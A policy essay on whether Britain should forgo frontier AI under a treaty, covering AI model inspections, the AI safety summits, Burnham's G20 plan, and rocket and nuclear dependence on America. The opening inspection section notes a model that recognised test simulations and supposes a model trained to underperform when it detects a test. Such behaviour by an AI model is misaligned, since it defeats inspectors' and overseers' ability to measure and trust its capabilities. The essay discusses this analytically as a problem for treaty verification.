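If an agreement capped the compute used to train any one model, inspectors would need to count chips, read power meters and work out what a data centre had been used for. AISI's staff understand AI workloads, which would help, but little of their published work is about such inspections. If the agreement instead banned models above some level of capability, AISI's tests would be much closer to what inspectors would need.

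Those tests would have to meet a higher standard in a treaty than in safety research. Mythos Preview's performance kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that it would have improved further with more tokens. A model could therefore pass or fail depending on how many tokens the inspectors used, so the treaty would have to fix that number. It would also have to require far more than ten attempts per model, because a government accused of cheating would readily blame the result on chance.

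Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. A state that wanted to hide what its model could do might train it to underperform whenever it recognised a test. A state with a secret model would not hand it over for testing, so inspectors would still have to search data centres.

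China would object to AISI as an inspector because AISI works closely with the American centre and with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It might accept British experts on the staff of an international inspectorate more readily than AISI itself. The United States could also object to opening its laboratories to inspectors who also work for a foreign government.

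Britain would have a conflict of interest as well. If it had given up frontier AI in return for privileged access to American models, its inspectors would be checking the country that provided that access. Britain could lose that access if they reported an unwelcome finding. Its inspectors would be credible only if the treaty guaranteed their right to test and barred the United States from withdrawing it in retaliation.

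## What influence has Britain gained by convening AI safety talks?

A treaty has to be negotiated before anyone can inspect compliance with it, and since 2023 Britain has tried to be the country that brings the negotiators together. Hosting a summit gets any country attention, but it brings influence only if other governments and developers then act differently. If Britain has gained such influence, it needs to know whether that influence would survive giving up frontier AI.

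### Bletchley and Seoul

Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together, but took on no binding duties.

Getting both China and the United States to sign the Bletchley Declaration was Sunak's main achievement. His predecessor, Liz Truss, had urged him not to invite China. But China did not stay closely involved. The next day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that states should help test models before release. China also did not sign the ministers' statement at the following summit, and in 2025 it proposed its own world AI organisation, based in Shanghai.

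Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul, according to the industry body techUK. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed safety commitments there, and four more joined later. Most of the publicly verifiable promises come from this summit and the one before it.

| Promise | Made at | What happened |
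|---|---|---|
| An international scientific report on AI risks | Bletchley | Kept, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Government testing before release | Bletchley | Partly kept; developers decide whether to take part |
| Companies publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit | Seoul | About a dozen of the 20 had done so by spring 2025 |
| Governments propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Seoul | Lapsed |
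| National testing institutes work together | Seoul | Kept; they formed a network in November 2024 |

The companies' safety frameworks are good evidence of Britain's influence. Each had to set out which risks the company would treat as intolerable and what it would do about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so Britain can't take credit for those. But Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline, and their promise in Seoul is the obvious explanation for the timing.

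Companies have been less reliable in keeping their promises. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a full account of its safety testing, and 60 MPs and peers accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. The companies had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its strictest version of that promise, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. Britain had no way to enforce either company's commitments.

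Britain's clearest success was getting other governments to copy AISI. The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit, less than a week after Sunak announced Britain's, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed. The US government was already preparing new AI policies, so Britain may only have led it to act sooner. The institutes have since run joint tests of models. In December 2025 their network dropped the word "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator.

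The scientific report was also a British idea, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the writing, and AISI provides the staff who organise it. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the report is meant to make the science of frontier risk more rigorous and build consensus. The report has usefully given officials in dozens of countries the same account of the evidence, but it is hard to name a government that changed a policy because of it. The United States reportedly declined to back the second edition.

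Some of Britain's influence came from less publicized work. Britain helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first AI treaty. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also helped develop a method for assessing AI's effects on people's rights, which the council adopted. The convention does not limit who may train a model, but it shows that British experts can shape a binding text without a frontier developer's backing.

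### Paris, a new name, and Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from AI safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", as the law firm Wiggin records. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

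The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The criticism was reasonable, since the declaration contained little about the extreme risks that Britain had organised Bletchley to discuss. But refusing alongside Vance made Britain look like it was following Washington, and Onwurah said she was disappointed. No other major power changed its position because Britain stayed out. The refusal may have earned some American goodwill, though nobody can show how much.

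Three days later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on crime and national security, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June. The British change probably did not cause the American one, since both governments were adapting to a White House that disliked the word.

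About 90 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration at the Delhi summit in February 2026, this time including Britain, the United States and China. They could agree because the text was voluntary. Britain was one delegation among many, and the summits' titles had by then changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Whatever influence Britain retained from Bletchley came through the report and the network of institutes, where AISI's staff did much of the work.

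### Burnham's plan

Burnham wants to make frontier safety central again. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would draw up "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He argued that Britain was well placed to do this because it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, works with China and India, and sits on the UN Security Council.

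The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) confirmed the same day that G20 leaders would meet in Manchester in November 2027. On 30 November Burnham gave the planned agreement its central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was worried about AI that could build its own successors with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office announced that AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and that Burnham had offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the Manchester summit.

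Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. The G20 includes both, which makes it a sensible place to try, but it works by consensus and has no power to make law. As chair, Britain can choose what the leaders discuss and which other countries to invite, but it cannot outvote anyone.

President Donald Trump has already refused, telling the same assembly hours before Burnham's speech that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". A week later he brought industry leaders to the White House to sign a one-page accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed it, and that Trump called it "morally binding".

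The accord is closer to Burnham's guardrails than the two leaders' speeches suggest. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to stop their tools from hacking into other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Burnham also wants independent checks, but he and Trump disagree about who should be able to see the results and act on them. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", whereas Burnham wants developers to tell governments and the public about risks and incidents.

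That leaves some room for a deal. Basu notes that the accord vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Britain could ask the six companies to open the same audits to other governments. If they agreed to this modest request only because Britain had asked, that would count as influence, whereas a Manchester Compact that merely repeated the accord with more signatures would not.

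Burnham compares his plan with Britain's role in the financial crisis, when it brought the leading economies together. Gordon Brown's London summit of April 2009 produced large commitments, including a tripling of the International Monetary Fund's lending resources. But the American government wanted an agreement then. George W. Bush had called the first G20 leaders' summit five months earlier, and every member was losing money. Burnham now has to persuade an American government that thinks it is winning.

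### What American access costs at the table

Britain has competitors in convening AI safety talks. At the UN in September, Norway and Finland led an initiative for global AI rules that more than 20 countries supported, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister signed what appears to be the same statement. Singapore has proposed a UN convention on AI safety. Burnham welcomed Norway's proposal but did not sign it. He said that the G20 plan would bring such efforts together.

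Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said AISI's special access to American models was "partly why" the government would want to stay in step with Washington, Hits Radio reported. He thought Britain should sign anyway and then offer to broker the proposal's application with the United States.

If Jones is right about the motive, Britain already holds back in diplomacy to keep its access to American models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that Washington cut off AISI's access to unreleased models that autumn and restored it in October, which reminded Britain that it could lose this access. Burnham still contradicted Trump in public at the UN, but the wish to keep access may well have stopped him from joining more than 20 friendly governments in a non-binding statement.

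### Can Britain lead without a law of its own?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, asked about one on 30 November, indicated that common international principles should come first. There is no timetable for a law to follow them. If he waits for the Manchester summit, a bill could hardly become law before late 2028, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029.

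Ministers can cite the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and bring data centres under its rules. This would help Britain defend itself against AI-enabled hacking, but the bill applies to the organisations that might be attacked, and Burnham accepted that it does not fully deal with AI.

Kanishka Narayan has claimed that Britain has, in effect, already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told an audience at the Labour conference that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating" the position. A developer that trains on other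 people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit, but it can buy licences or use its own material.

Narayan's claim would also weaken Britain's bargaining position if it were offered a treaty, because other countries would have little reason to compensate it for promising not to do something its own AI minister says is already illegal.

The Bletchley summit is evidence that a country can lead on binding AI rules abroad without having them at home, which critics deny. Britain had no frontier AI law in 2023, yet it got the United States and China to sign the same declaration and persuaded other governments to set up AI safety institutes. The EU passed a detailed AI Act the following year and has had no more success than Britain in getting Washington and Beijing to accept common limits.

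The criticism applies more strongly to the Manchester Compact because Burnham is now asking for more than a declaration. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's own framework for AI safety. Britain has no mandatory incident reporting, no independent verification of developers' safety claims and no power to halt a deployment. Burnham's guardrails cover many of the same issues, so an American or Chinese official could fairly ask why Britain has not required any of this itself.

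The financial crisis also supports the critics' argument. In October 2008 Brown's government put public money directly into failing British banks, and the United States and several European governments took similar steps within days. Other leaders had therefore already copied one of Brown's policies when he hosted the London summit, whereas Burnham has no comparable policy to show them in Manchester.

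Britain has reasons to hesitate before legislating. The companies that matter most are based in the United States and China, so a British law could reach them mainly through what they sell or do in Britain. Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies. British officials have nevertheless threatened to legislate if developers do not give the government full sight of new models. Companies will take that threat more seriously once there is a draft bill.

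A narrow law would avoid much of the problem. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes one that builds on developers' existing voluntary commitments and leaves technical details such as thresholds and model access to expert bodies. Parliament could start with the promises companies made in Seoul, and Burnham would not need to wait for Manchester to do this. American developers would find it awkward to call those duties unreasonable, and Burnham would have a working example to offer the G20.

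### Would giving up frontier AI make Britain a better broker?

Supporters of an honest-broker role could argue that a country with no frontier model to protect has less to gain from the rules it proposes. South Africa is a good precedent. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. At the 1995 conference on extending the treaty, its diplomats helped broker the compromise that made the treaty permanent. Because South Africa had given up its own bombs, they had credibility with states that distrusted the nuclear powers.

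China would probably object to Britain as a broker because Britain is close to the United States. Whether Cosine finishes Lumen would matter very little to that objection. On the day Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker, he also announced a new defence partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, meant to help protect infrastructure and deter adversaries. Giving up frontier AI for privileged access to American models would give Beijing a further reason to doubt British neutrality if it made British hospitals, banks and cyber defences depend on those models.

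Others fear that Britain would lose its place in the talks. A House of Lords committee gave an early version of this warning in 2024, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee said that too narrow a focus on safety would leave Britain behind its competitors, with less international influence and a strategic dependence on foreign technology companies. There is some historical support for this fear. Britain took part in the Moscow negotiations with the United States and the Soviet Union over the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 because it had nuclear weapons.

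But Britain does not have the AI equivalent of those weapons. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit without owning a frontier developer, as India did with its own summit, and Norway is gathering signatures without one. If Washington and Beijing ever negotiate limits on training, they will probably do so alone at first, and an unfulfilled British ambition to build a frontier model is unlikely to get Burnham invited. He would have a better chance if both sides wanted AISI's advice, so Britain has another reason to resist a treaty that bans research as well as training runs.

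Both arguments therefore overstate what the promise would do to Britain's standing with the two largest powers. The promise could matter more to countries like Britain, such as Canada, Japan, France and South Korea. Each would have to decide whether to forgo frontier AI and would be reluctant to go first. A British promise would influence them, especially if it took effect only when they made the same one. If Britain made the promise before Manchester and asked for nothing in return, it would have little left to offer them.

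## What happened when Britain gave up its own rockets?

Britain twice stopped building its own rockets and relied on American ones instead. In 1960 the government cancelled Blue Streak, a missile for carrying British nuclear warheads, and in 1971 it cancelled Black Arrow, a small rocket for launching satellites. Britain learned how far it could rely on an American substitute and how hard it was to return to a field it had left. However, it had not promised another country that it would give up either rocket, whereas a treaty might require it to forgo frontier AI.

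### Blue Streak

In the early 1950s Britain could deliver a nuclear bomb only by aircraft. By the mid-1950s Soviet air defences were becoming a serious threat to its V-bombers, according to NASASpaceflight's *On the 50th anniversary of Black Arrow* (2021). Nobody could yet shoot down a ballistic missile. In August 1955, according to Wynn's *RAF Nuclear Deterrent Forces*, the Air Staff asked for one with a range of 2,000 nautical miles, which was enough to reach Moscow.

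America was already developing such weapons, but British planners were not sure that it would risk nuclear war to defend London. *A Vertical Empire*, Hill's (2012) history of British rocketry, adds that governments wanted the bomb for influence as well as security, to keep Britain among the leading powers.

The first contracts, in November 1955, came with an estimate of £50.75 million for ten years' work. According to Hansard (1969), the official record of Parliament, the government had spent £65 million by April 1960 without a flight, and winding the project down took the total to £84 million. The defence minister, Harold Watkinson, told MPs that completing the project would have cost £500 million to £600 million (Hansard, 1960).

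Blue Streak burned liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not keep it fuelled and ready for long. It therefore needed underground launchers that could survive an attack, and each site would have covered about three acres. In late 1959 a group of senior officials and officers concluded that 300 to 400 Soviet missiles with three-megaton warheads could destroy 95 per cent of the launchers. Britain would have had to fire first or on a radar warning alone. The heads of the armed forces then told Watkinson that they attached "no military value" to Blue Streak, and he announced its cancellation on 13 April 1960.

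Hill thinks the study was "at best, disingenuous". The Soviet Union would have had to fire about 1,200 megatons at Britain while America stood by, and the same attack would have destroyed most of the bombers too. He thinks many of those involved already wanted to cancel Blue Streak. The Navy feared losing money for ships, and part of it wanted Polaris, an American submarine-launched missile. The air force preferred flying aircraft to guarding underground launchers, and the Treasury had opposed the cost for years. Hill makes a good case, because the study did judge the launchers more harshly than the bombers. But Blue Streak was expensive, and a fairer study might only have delayed its cancellation.

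### Skybolt

The officials could recommend cancellation because America was developing an alternative, Skybolt, a missile that a bomber would launch from up to 1,000 nautical miles away. With it, the V-bombers could stay out of range of Soviet defences and remain useful until 1970 or later. The United States would pay almost all the development costs. Douglas, the manufacturer, estimated that the air force would pay £42 million to £48.5 million, plus about £2.5 million for development. Britain also let American Polaris submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland as a base.

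Several people saw the danger of relying on an American missile. George Brown, Labour's defence spokesman, pointed out on the day of the announcement that Skybolt did not yet exist and nobody could know whether it ever would. Sir Steuart Mitchell, the government's chief expert on guided weapons, had already called it alarming to consider "putting our deterrent shirt on an American plan". Watkinson himself had warned a colleague that choosing an American weapon could mean "losing the ability to develop missiles on our own".

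In late 1962 President John F. Kennedy's administration decided to cancel Skybolt because it was expensive, its tests had gone badly, and America had several better ways to deliver a warhead. The US Air Force had wanted Skybolt mainly to clear a path for its bombers through Soviet air defences, whereas Britain was relying on it for its entire future deterrent. The administration meant Britain no harm, but it had little reason to keep paying for a weapon that mattered far more to Britain than to the United States.

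### Nassau

Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December 1962. Kennedy offered to continue Skybolt if Britain shared the cost. Macmillan refused, saying that "the lady's virtue has been impugned". He asked for Polaris instead, and Kennedy agreed.

Macmillan was in a strong bargaining position, considering that his main supplier had just let him down. America had broken an understanding with Britain, which was hosting its submarines, and an American refusal to supply another weapon might have brought down his government. Britain made its own warheads, with American help under a 1958 nuclear agreement. It also had bombers that would remain useful for several years, so he did not need a new weapon at once.

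He also had a fallback, though not a very good one. Sir James Lighthill, who ran the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aerospace research centre, sent him a plan for a missile based on Black Knight, a British research rocket that had flown 14 times. Lighthill thought Britain could have 50 missiles for about £100 million, with the first in service in about four years. Hill considers this the most viable independent option Britain had. The plan probably did little to persuade Kennedy, but Lighthill could suggest it only because Britain still had a working rocket team more than two years after cancelling Blue Streak.

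Under the sales agreement of April 1963, America supplied the missiles, while Britain built the submarines and the warheads. Britain paid the US Navy's price plus 5 per cent towards research and development, a small share of what America had spent on inventing Polaris. The whole force, including four submarines, cost between £300 million and £400 million to set up, much of it spent in British shipyards.

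| Plan | Cost to Britain, in the money of the time |
|---|---|
| Blue Streak, as first estimated in 1955 | £51 million |
| Completing Blue Streak, as estimated in 1960 | £500 million to £600 million |
| Skybolt, as estimated before Britain chose it | £45 million to £51 million |
| Skybolt, still to be spent in December 1962 | about £100 million |
| Lighthill's 50 missiles | about £100 million |
| Polaris | £300 million to £400 million |

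These figures do not all cover the same things, and Lighthill's was a hurried guess from an organisation that wanted the work. Still, Polaris probably cost less than completing Blue Streak would have, and it was a much better weapon because the Soviet Union could not easily find a submarine at sea.

Britain kept control over firing the missiles. Under the terms agreed at Nassau, it would use them to defend the Western alliance, except where its government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake" (*Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, American Presidency Project). Peter Thorneycroft, by then defence minister, told MPs that this decision was "for Her Majesty's Government alone" (Hansard, 1963).

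Britain had less control over maintaining its Polaris missiles, since it relied on America for spare parts and technical support. If America had ended its help, the force would have decayed over some years, but the missiles already in British submarines would not have stopped working immediately. The closest AI equivalent would be a copy of an American model's weights on British computers. Britain would have far less control over a model it could use only through an American company's servers than it had over Polaris.

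Nassau also counted against Britain in Europe. In January 1963 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, vetoed Britain's application to join the European Communities. Butler (2016), in *National prestige and in(ter)dependence*, a doctoral thesis on British space policy, says de Gaulle's main criticism was that Britain was too close to America, as Nassau had shown. He might well have vetoed the application even without Nassau.

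The second cost came when America moved on to newer missiles while Britain kept Polaris. Soviet missile defences were improving, so Britain developed its own upgrade, Chevaline, to get warheads past them. Successive governments kept it secret until 1980, by which time the bill was about £1 billion. Britain could do this only because it still designed its own warheads. A country that bought a complete system and kept no expertise would have had to accept whatever its supplier offered next.

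### Black Arrow

After cancelling Blue Streak as a weapon, Britain offered it as the first stage of a European satellite launcher, and seven countries formed an organisation to build the launcher. Butler reports that no launch of all three stages succeeded, and that from 1966 Britain threatened to leave the organisation almost every year.

Black Arrow, announced in 1964, was a smaller, purely British project. The three-stage rocket was based on Black Knight, had an estimated development cost of £10 million, and could put roughly 100 kilograms into low orbit. Companies and government researchers would use it to test satellite parts in space. The Treasury opposed it from the start. In 1965, one of its officials asked why British scientists needed the experience when nobody had decided what satellites Britain would launch.

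The first test, in 1969, failed when the rocket went out of control about a minute after launch. The second, in March 1970, worked but carried no satellite. The third, in September 1970, failed to reach orbit because the system that pressurised a fuel tank leaked.

Officials then asked Lord Penney, who had led Britain's atomic bomb project, to review the programme. He found that building one rocket a year gave Britain too few launches to prove that Black Arrow was reliable, but more than it needed for its satellites. He recommended buying American launchers once Britain was sure it could get them on acceptable terms.

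Butler shows that Penney's review was less neutral than it seemed. A. Goodson, who ran the government's space branch, had favoured moving money from the rocket to satellites since at least 1968, and he commissioned Penney after the failed launch to give that view more authority. As with Blue Streak, the officials who arranged the review wanted the programme to end. Penney's reasoning is sounder than that of the Blue Streak study, though, because Black Arrow did have almost no customers.

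According to Butler, the rocket cost £9 million a year, compared with £2 million for satellites. The £9 million may be a total rather than an annual cost, because another estimate put the whole development at £10 million. Either way, the rocket took most of the money, and officials wanted to spend more on satellites that could win commercial orders.

Ministers approved the cancellation in May 1971. Edward Heath, the prime minister, then delayed it because he feared offending France, which had suggested working together on a French launcher while Britain was negotiating to join the European Communities. He gave way in July, and the government announced the decision on the 29th.

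The government let one more launch go ahead because it had already spent most of the money. On 28 October 1971, three months after the government cancelled the programme, a Black Arrow took off from Woomera in Australia and put Prospero, a 66-kilogram test satellite, into orbit, where it remains.

### Did America withdraw an offer of free launches?

According to a popular story, America persuaded Britain to cancel Black Arrow by offering it launches on generous terms, then withdrew the offer. Accounts of the offer differ. Wight Aviation Museum's *Black Arrow History* says that America offered cheap launches on its Scout rocket. University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Black Arrow* describes a plan to exchange rides on Black Arrow and Scout, which fell through when Britain cancelled Black Arrow. Hill writes that an offer of free launches "evaporated" after the cancellation, but cites no document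 for it.

The official papers that Hill and Butler quote suggest otherwise. Penney told the ministry to formally ask the Americans as soon as possible whether launchers were available and on what terms, which would have been odd advice if Britain already had a firm offer. He also wrote that Scout or Thor-Delta rockets "should be bought as necessary". In April 1971 the head of the Royal Aircraft Establishment's space department was still warning of difficulties "unless US assurances on launcher availability were cast-iron".

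The next British technology satellite, X4, went up on an American Scout rocket in March 1974, the year Penney had expected. The United States therefore did provide a launch after Britain gave up Black Arrow.

The story may have grown out of an earlier arrangement. In 1962 NASA launched Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, for free as part of a joint scientific project, and someone could easily have assumed that the same terms applied to Black Arrow's satellites. An American official may have made an informal offer that left no record, but the ministers who cancelled Black Arrow were acting on advice to pay for its replacement. So the story is poor evidence that America lures allies into dependence and then breaks its word. Skybolt is a better example of that risk, although America offered Britain something better within weeks.

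### Were the cancellations mistakes?

When Parliament debated the cancellation of Blue Streak in 1960, the Conservative MP William Farey-Jones said it would put British space science "in pawn to the United States for the next twenty-five to fifty years". Smithsonian magazine calls Britain the only nation to have developed the ability to launch satellites and then abandoned it.

Butler disagrees with historians who treat Black Arrow as a symbol of national decline. In his account, officials chose to leave a small, dated launcher and enter the growing market for communications satellites. He counts Hill among these historians, which is a little unfair. Hill finds Penney's conclusions hard to dispute and says the decision not to build large launchers was arguably correct, though he also thinks the systems Britain abandoned could have made money in the 1980s and 1990s.

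Cancelling Black Arrow was sensible because the rocket was far too small to put a useful communications satellite into the high orbit customers wanted, and a bigger one would have cost much more. But Britain also gave up the option of expanding a small programme later. The European Space Agency, which replaced the failed launcher organisation, first flew its Ariane rocket in 1979 and went on to win a large share of the commercial launch market. France led Ariane's development and paid for most of it. Britain joined the agency but concentrated on satellites, and its companies became good at building them.

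France and Germany had a particular reason to keep developing rockets. America agreed to launch their communications satellite, Symphonie, in 1974 only on condition that they did not use it commercially. Britain had less trouble buying launches because its small test satellites did not threaten American business. An AI supplier might likewise be generous to British hospitals but much less so to a British company that wanted to compete with it.

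Britain has been slow to return to rocketry. In 2021, fifty years after Prospero, NASASpaceflight wrote that the British launch industry was on the verge of a return. The first attempt to reach orbit from British soil, in January 2023, used an American company's rocket and failed.

### Why did Britain get a new bargain only once?

When the United States cancelled Skybolt, Britain still wanted a deterrent. It also had something to bargain with, because it had given up its own rockets but kept its warheads, its bombers and many of its engineers. Macmillan had to bring home a replacement, and Kennedy had reasons to help him.

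Ending Black Arrow caused no comparable crisis. The American substitute worked, few voters cared about small test satellites, and no prime minister had staked his reputation on a British launcher. Nothing forced a new negotiation, so Britain became a customer. The engineers found other work or retired, and Hill notes that the test sites and equipment disappeared too.

Britain was legally free to start again throughout this time, but for decades that freedom was of little use because Britain would have had to pay to rebuild everything. A clause letting Britain leave an AI treaty after ten years would be of just as little use unless Britain had kept enough people and compute to act on it.

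### How far do rockets resemble AI?

Rockets were easier for ministers to give up than frontier AI would be. The state paid for the rockets and was their main customer, so it could end either programme by ending the contracts. Most frontier AI work in London belongs to American companies with their own money and customers. Ministers could not stop that work by cutting a budget, and it would not end, as Black Arrow did, just because they had lost interest.

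A rocket also has a narrow purpose. Britain could buy Polaris once because it only had to carry a warhead to its target. With one major upgrade, it did that from 1968 to 1996, even though America had better missiles for most of that time. A frontier model starts to fall behind within months, so Britain would need a right to each successor, however good the first model was. It would rely on that right in hospitals, banks and cyber defence rather than in one branch of the Navy.

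Frontier AI also has a different kind of supplier. Kennedy's government controlled Polaris, so he could promise it to Macmillan after three days of talks. Private companies own frontier models, so Britain would need both a company and the US government to agree to privileged access, and either could later end it. Competition gives Britain some protection against the company, because a rival might sell it a similar model, but none against a US government order that covered every developer.

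Britain would also have less time to react to losing a frontier model than it had when Skybolt was cancelled in 1962. The V-bombers filled the gap until the first Polaris patrol in 1968. The US government could cut off access to a cloud model in a day, so Britain would need a fallback already running, probably an open-weight model.

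## Can a treaty make American technology dependable for Britain?

Britain could rely less on a fallback if the United States promised in writing not to cut it off. The two countries have a long record of such promises. They have shared intercepted communications since the Second World War and nuclear weapon designs since 1958, and they have worked with Australia on military technology since 2021 through the AUKUS partnership.

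### Nuclear weapons

In 1943 Britain merged its atomic bomb project into the larger American one. The next year Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries chose to end it. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, few people in Washington knew about the agreement, and someone had misfiled the American copy among naval papers. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the US government from giving nuclear weapons information to any foreign country. Senator Brien McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have proposed the act if he had seen the wartime agreement.

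Britain built a bomb anyway and tested it in October 1952. In November 1957, after some disappointing attempts, it tested a hydrogen bomb of about 1.8 megatons. Congress loosened the McMahon Act the following summer, and on 3 July 1958 Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement. They exchange weapon designs, nuclear materials and submarine reactor technology under the agreement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* calls it the basis for cooperation on keeping Britain's deterrent safe and reliable.

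The agreement binds both governments in international law, but each shares only what it judges will not put its own security at unreasonable risk, so either can refuse a particular transfer without breaking the agreement. Under the 1958 text, a government that wanted to stop exchanging information altogether had to give at least a year's notice, and could stop only after ten years or at five-year intervals after that.

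Britain and the United States used to have to renew the arrangement for transferring nuclear material and equipment every ten years, according to *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2018), a briefing from the anti-nuclear campaign CND. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports that an amendment signed in July 2024 removed the end date. In the UK Parliament motion *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), 27 MPs objected that this ended regular review. They have a point about democratic control, but a country that depends on the supply has good reason to want the supplier to have fewer chances to reconsider. The change also had support from both American parties. Two Republican senators, a Democrat and an independent proposed the extension in Congress, according to Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation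 Pact*.

Britain has given America material and help in return for its access. Between 1960 and 1979 it sent America about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in exchange for enriched uranium and tritium, a gas used in warheads. It lent Christmas Island in the Pacific for American tests in 1962. Its warhead scientists also check and challenge American work.

The arrangement has lasted 68 years without a known breakdown, and it helped Britain get Polaris in 1962. But it did not protect Britain from decisions the United States made about its own programme. Britain had tested its warheads in Nevada since 1962, so when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, Britain had to stop too.

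### Did the hydrogen bomb buy the agreement?

Many people in Britain believe that the country's own nuclear weapons work won it American cooperation, and American law supports them. The 1958 amendment to the US Atomic Energy Act let the government share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, and only Britain qualified. When the two countries' scientists met that summer, the Americans also had less reason to keep secrets that the British had evidently worked out for themselves.

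Fear of falling behind the Soviet Union probably explains the timing of President Dwight Eisenhower's promise to change the law better than Britain's hydrogen bomb test does. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, and three weeks later Eisenhower promised Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress for the change. Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test came two weeks after that, although Eisenhower already knew that Britain could build atomic bombs and was close to a hydrogen bomb.

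To get its agreement, Britain probably needed both its own weapons and American confidence that it would keep secrets. The two countries were already discussing renewed cooperation in 1949, but the talks collapsed after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in its bomb programme who had spied for the Soviet Union. France tested a bomb in 1960 and got no comparable agreement.

That is discouraging for a Britain that promised not to build frontier AI. It would be asking for the terms it got in 1958, but its position would be closer to that of West Germany, which promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. America later kept bombs in West Germany for German aircraft to carry in a war, but American troops guarded them and only the president could release them. West Germany got protection but not weapon designs.

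### Intelligence

In March 1946, five months before the McMahon Act, British and American officials signed a secret agreement to keep sharing intercepted foreign communications. It became known as UKUSA, and the group became the Five Eyes when Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined. The members share intercepted messages, translations and code-breaking methods by default, and the agreement commits them to keep exceptions to a minimum.

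UKUSA is much weaker in law than the nuclear agreement. Two boards of officials signed it without a vote in Parliament or Congress, and the governments published the text only in 2010. Either side can end it at any time by giving notice. It probably survived 1946 partly because few members of Congress knew it existed.

It has lasted because both sides would lose a lot by ending it. Britain contributes GCHQ's analysts, listening posts in places such as Cyprus, and access to undersea cables that come ashore in Cornwall. It also hosts a large American listening station at Menwith Hill in Yorkshire. The Guardian reported in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years. When the NSA's computers failed for about three days in January 2000, GCHQ reportedly covered some of its work.

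Members have still interrupted the sharing several times:

- In 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a cut in intelligence to Britain during a quarrel over European policy. By most accounts it was brief and incomplete, partly because the two countries' systems were hard to separate.
- In 1985 the United States cut much of its intelligence to New Zealand, which had refused a visit by an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons. New Zealand stayed in the group but took more than twenty years to recover full access.
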